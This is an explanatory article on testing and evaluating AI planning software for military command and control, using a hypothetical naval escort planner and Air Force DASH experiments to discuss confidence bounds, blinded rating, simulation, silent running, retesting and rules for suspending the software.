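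In May 2026 the Air Force's MASH experiment linked three tools from different companies to identify objects, match available capabilities to them and generate plans. One captain said that his team completed five or six taskings in the time it had previously needed for one. Ohlund told DefenseScoop, in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, that data analysis was still under way. Accuracy matters more in a chain, because if each of three tools is right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 91 per cent of the time. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* mentions data on operators' workload from the most recent event but gives no figures for viability.

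### How far to trust a score

Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense says how many plans the 97 per cent is based on, who rated them, or whether the raters knew which plans came from software. Breaking Defense writes only that "the Air Force evaluated" the plans. In an earlier experiment, members of the sponsoring team assessed speed, correctness and completeness themselves, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. If they did so again in DASH 3, they were evaluating an experiment in which they had a stake.

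A success rate of 97 per cent is less certain when it comes from fewer plans. If 32 of 33 plans succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 84 to 99.9 per cent. If 320 of 330 succeeded, it would run from about 94.5 to 98.5 per cent. A ship's commander would want to know which of these results the Air Force had, because a tool that fails one time in six needs much closer checking than one that fails one time in fifty.

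Picking the tool with the highest score also tends to overstate how good it is. If all seven teams' tools produced viable plans 90 per cent of the time, and assessors rated 33 plans from each, there would be a 66 per cent chance that at least one tool scored 97 per cent or better. The Air Force could correct for this by testing the winning tool on a fresh set of problems and reporting only the second score.

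But small samples alone probably don't explain the gap between software and people. If the human score came from 16 viable plans out of 33, its confidence interval would be about 31 to 66 per cent, well below the software's. The prepared data and the unfamiliar problems are more plausible reasons to doubt that the gap would be as large in a real headquarters.

When a tool makes no mistakes at all, its true failure rate may still be above zero. The highest rate p that is reasonably compatible with n independent trials and no failures satisfies:

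(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This is the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound. If the true failure rate were higher, a run of that length with no failures would happen less than one time in 20.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% |
| 300 | About 1% |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| 5,000 | About 0.06% |

To show that fewer than 1 per cent of a tool's recommendations are dangerous, a navy needs about 300 independent trials with no dangerous recommendation. If one trial produces a dangerous recommendation, the navy needs about 470 trials in total.

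### Deciding what to prove

Verification shows that the software meets its specification, and validation shows that it is good enough for its intended use. A planner that always keeps frigate C out of the forbidden waters passes verification on that point. It may still fail validation if its plans depend on merchant ships keeping a formation that their masters can't hold.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) say in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that to justify confidence in a system, a navy has to state a claim, gather evidence, and explain why the test evidence supports the claim about the system in service. They consider this explanation the weakest part for agentic AI, meaning software that pursues a goal by choosing its own sources and tools, often with a memory of earlier work.

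A review of 240 documented test practices found that established methods assume a system's behaviour stays within known bounds and doesn't change after the test. An agent that keeps a memory can behave differently a week later, even if nobody has updated it. The review concludes that testers can still support narrow claims about such agents, but not a broad claim that the system works. This criticism applies less to a fixed program that calculates fuel or searches a set list of stations.

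To be testable, a claim about the escort planner must be more specific than "gives good advice". One such claim might be that, for up to four frigates in this strait and with tracks less than two minutes old, no more than 1 per cent of the plans it displays break a recorded limit. Another could cover how often experienced officers find a serious fault that the checks missed.

NATO's principles, the UK's JSP 936 and the US directive on autonomous weapons set no maximum error rate, so the people who approve the system have to choose most of these numbers. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 Ministry of Defence definition of test and evaluation as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence to understand and improve systems and to assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it announced its Agent Network,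 but the announcement gave no pass mark. Detailed test manuals may be more specific.

A reasonable sequence of tests would start with cheap ones that find obvious faults and end with the few that need ships.

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint checks | Plans respect the recorded speeds, fuel, boundaries and caveats | Whether the records are right or the plan is wise |
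| Blinded expert rating | Experienced officers find the plans sound without knowing who wrote them | Whether the plans would work |
| Simulation | How plans do against opponents the developers did not prepare for | The effect of anything missing from the simulator |
| Silent running | How the software copes with live data and a real staff's problems | What would have happened if the staff had followed it |
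| Exercises at sea | Whether a crew can use it on a working ship | Rare failures, or the behaviour of a real enemy |
| Retesting | Whether an update has broken something that worked | Faults that no test case covers |

### Constraint checks and blind ratings

Testers can measure how reliably the constraint checks work by planting mistakes. They might write 300 plans that each break one rule, for example by making a helicopter flight ten minutes too long or ignoring a caveat that takes effect at midnight, and mix them with 300 legal plans. If the checker catches every planted mistake, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on its miss rate for mistakes of that kind. The legal plans are needed because a checker that rejected everything would also catch every mistake. But the test covers only rules that somebody thought to write, and a plan to use the infrared weapon would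 still pass if the program had no weather data.

Expert raters then judge what can't be checked by rules. They should not know which plans came from software, because some officers mark a machine's work more harshly and others may be impressed by it. An unusually careful experiment in the early 2000s tested CADET, a US Army planning aid. Nine officers, mostly on active duty and mainly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five scenarios from 0 to 10. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) reports that the researchers assigned the plans to the officers at random and did not tell them how each plan was made.

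The staff had written their plans by hand, which could have revealed who wrote each plan, so the researchers copied them into a computer spreadsheet. They also made a second version of CADET's plans that looked as if people had written them, with the content unchanged, according to *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016). If officers graded the two versions differently, the style was affecting their judgement. A modern test should also ask raters to guess who wrote each plan, since mostly correct guesses would show that the disguise had failed.

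The officers gave both kinds of plan nearly the same grades, although CADET's took about 20 minutes to produce and the staff's took about 16 hours of work. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) describes the difference in quality as statistically insignificant. This is encouraging for software that fills in detail, but CADET started from the same courses of action as the staff, so the experiment didn't test whether it could generate a good one. An insignificant difference also doesn't prove that the plans were equally good, particularly with only five scenarios. To claim equality, researchers would have to decide beforehand how large a difference matters, say one point out of ten, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin.

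Raters also disagree with one another. A common measure of agreement is kappa, which removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two officers each call 80 per cent of plans viable and agree on 80 per cent of them. Chance alone would give 0.8² + 0.2² = 68 per cent agreement, so kappa is only 0.375. The four planners in MA-Bench reached moderate agreement, with a score of 0.42 on a version of kappa for several raters. A viability score from one officer would therefore depend partly on which officer the organisers had picked. At least two officers should rate each plan independently before they discuss it, and the report should include their disagreements.

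More detailed marking instructions would probably raise agreement, but they may also make raters miss useful points that nobody listed. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a paper on AI judges and wargame umpires, proposes an experiment to measure this trade-off and a check in which two wargamers would review 40 AI rulings without seeing the AI's verdicts, but it lists both as future work. Until someone runs that experiment, raters could write down a plan's strengths and weaknesses in their own words before using the marking instructions.

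Planted errors are useful here as well. If experts catch 60 per cent of the bad plans hidden among the rest and never reject a good one, a rated viability of 97 per cent means that about 95 per cent of the plans are actually viable. The correction is larger when the rated viability is lower, so a rating of 85 per cent would mean that 75 per cent are viable.

### Simulated and real opponents

A simulation lets testers try the same plan against many enemy responses, so it can reveal a plan that works only if the enemy responds as the plan assumes. Testers should use opponents that the developers have not seen, preferably built by another team, and some should change their tactics after watching the escort. Testing against a single opponent can be misleading, as Huang and colleagues' results with Qwen showed. Testers should report the worst results separately, because an average over easy and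 hard opponents hides them.

Suppose the escort planner loses no merchant ships in 5,000 simulated passages, about as many runs as GhostPlay@Sea reported, and then none in 30 passages in exercises at sea. The upper bounds on its failure rate are 0.06 per cent in the simulator and 10 per cent at sea. The simulator's bound is lower, but if the simulator has no stale tracks, the 5,000 runs cannot reveal a fault that stale tracks cause. The 30 passages at sea have a 96 per cent chance of showing that fault at least once if it ruins one real passage in ten, but only a 26 per cent chance if it ruins one in a hundred.

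The simulated runs may also count for less than 5,000, because runs of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. If m runs share each scenario and their results have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent runs is roughly:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 20 scenarios, 250 runs of each and a correlation of 0.2 between runs of the same scenario, the 5,000 runs provide about as much information as 98 independent runs. The upper bound then rises from 0.06 per cent to about 3 per cent. Adding scenarios would help much more than adding runs. The same problem affects exercises, since 30 attacks on one crew in one week of good weather are far from 30 independent trials.

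### Running silently beside a staff

In silent running, the software receives the same live data as a working staff and records its advice, but the staff can't see the advice, so it can't mislead them. The navy learns how the software handles late reports, conflicting tracks and changing orders. Testers can also count how often it recommends a forbidden action.

Reviewers can compare the recorded advice with what the staff did, but the staff may also be wrong. If the two agree on 80 of 100 decisions, independent officers should judge which choice was better in the other 20, without knowing which came from the software. Suppose they prefer the software's choice 14 times and the staff's six. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 12 per cent of the time if neither were better, so the navy would need more cases before drawing a conclusion.

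The software's forecasts are easier to check. For example, it might give a 30 per cent chance that armed boats will leave harbour by nightfall, given what the escort is actually doing. Testers can score each forecast as the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The average over many forecasts is called the Brier score, and lower is better. If boats leave harbour on 10 per cent of days, always forecasting 10 per cent scores 0.09, so the software's forecasts are useful only if they score below that. Good forecasts don't guarantee good plans, but software that consistently mispredicts what the boats will do will rank its options badly.

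Nobody can observe what would have happened if the staff had followed the hidden advice. An enemy might have reacted, and officers might have misread the recommendation or taken too long over it. A navy can learn about these effects only by letting people use the software.

### Testing the crew and the software together

Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* quotes Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on DASH, predicting that a team of people and machines will beat either one working alone. Testing this prediction requires results for all three arrangements. DASH 2 compared people alone with people using software. Without results for the software alone, such a comparison can't show whether the people improved the software's advice or made it worse.

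Suppose the software's recommendations are right in 85 of 100 cases. If officers wrongly change five of the good ones and correct three of the 15 bad ones, officers and software together are right in 83 cases, fewer than the software alone. If they correct nine bad ones instead of three, the total rises to 89. The navy could achieve that improvement by changing the display or the training rather than the algorithm.

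Bad recommendations from a good program are rare, so an ordinary exercise won't contain enough of them to measure how well officers catch them. If 5 per cent of the advice is wrong, 100 recommendations will include only about five errors. Instructors can plant more. If officers catch 24 of 30 planted errors, the detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 61 to 92 per cent. The officers should know that some errors are planted, but not how many or when they will appear. They will still be more alert than on a routine patrol, so the exercise probably overstates how many errors they would catch there.

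Testers should also vary the order in which crews work with and without the software, as the TADMUS researchers did. DASH 3 organisers rotated operators with different levels of experience through the event, according to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*. A naval test needs the same mix, since an expert captain may spot a mistake that a tired watch officer accepts. Testers should also measure the time people spend checking the software's advice. Corbett plans an in-person study of how AGAMOTTO affects leaders' workload and planning time.

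Exercises at sea combine these measurements on a moving ship, where links are unreliable and people have other duties and too little sleep. They can show that the display is unreadable in red night lighting or that a message takes four minutes to reach the next ship. Ships are expensive, so there will be few trials, and safety rules limit what the opposing side may do. Testers should save this stage for questions that can only be answered on a ship, and run some exercises in which the organisers hide the threat among ordinary traffic.

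### Retesting after an update

An update can improve the overall score while introducing a dangerous new error, so testers should run the old and new versions on the same cases and examine each result that changed. Suppose that in 300 cases an update corrects 12 failures and creates four. The navy may accept the update if the four new failures are slightly longer routes, but it should reject the update if one of them sends a frigate into forbidden waters.

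A test set becomes less reliable once developers have seen the cases, because they can then improve the score, sometimes unintentionally, without improving the advice. A navy therefore needs a second set that it keeps from the supplier and regularly updates with situations from recent patrols. It also needs to know exactly what it tested. Before each MA-Bench run, software compared a digital fingerprint of every document with the official version and logged the fingerprints used. A ship could do the same for its model, prompts, map data, caveats and scoring weights, since a change to any of them may alter the advice.

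Software that keeps a memory can change its answers while its version number stays the same, so earlier test results may no longer apply. Testers can clear the memory before each mission, which makes those results more relevant but discards whatever the software has learned. Otherwise they have to repeat a short test at set intervals and compare the answers. Richard and colleagues argue that some evidence can come only from use, so the decision to field such a system has to be renewed while it is in service.

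### Limits, logs and withdrawal

An approval should state the conditions that the evidence covers. For the escort planner, these could be one region, up to four frigates, a maximum age for tracks and a level of automation that requires an officer's approval. Adding a fifth frigate changes the number of possible plans and perhaps the time the software needs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports Major General Luke Cropsey's argument for starting with narrow uses, because officers then have a good idea of what the results should look like and can notice a strange one. However, this may leave crews without the software in the unfamiliar situations where they most want help.

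The program can enforce part of this itself by comparing the current situation with its approved limits. When the situation exceeds a limit, the display should show which one and switch to information only. Some limits depend on facts that no sensor provides, such as a new enemy tactic, so the staff must also be able to switch it by hand.

A useful log records the inputs, the software version and settings, every option the officer saw, what the officer did, and how long it took. It should also record which advice the officer rejected and why. Without this record, the navy can't tell a program that officers distrust from one that is often wrong. Recording must not slow the officer down during an attack, so the officer can give the reason afterwards.

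Monitoring can take months to detect a rise in the error rate. Suppose reviewers check 100 recommendations a month and normally find five wrong. They could set an alarm to sound at 12 or more errors, which would happen by chance in fewer than one month in 200. If the true error rate then doubled to 10 per cent, the alarm would sound in only about 30 per cent of months, so the average wait would be more than three months. A lower threshold would detect the change sooner but produce more false alarms. Dangerous mistakes therefore need a separate rule that takes effect after a single case.

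| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A forbidden recommendation reaches an officer | Suspend that function on every ship with the same version |
| Twelve or more errors in the monthly sample of 100 | Reduce the software to information only while testers investigate |
| The situation goes outside the approved limits | Switch to information only until it returns within them |
| Someone installs an untested update | Restore the last tested version |
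| The approval date passes without a new test | Stop using the software for advice |

Richard and colleagues call for expiry conditions of this kind and for a named person to be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. That person should be able to suspend the software without asking the office that bought it or the company that sold it. In a multinational group, a country that suspends a program should also tell the others at once, because they may be using the same version.

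The commander needs to know what the group will use if a fault appears during the escort. The staff may have to fall back on the previous version, which a ship with a poor satellite link can't download in time. Each ship should therefore carry a tested copy, and the crew should have practised restoring it.
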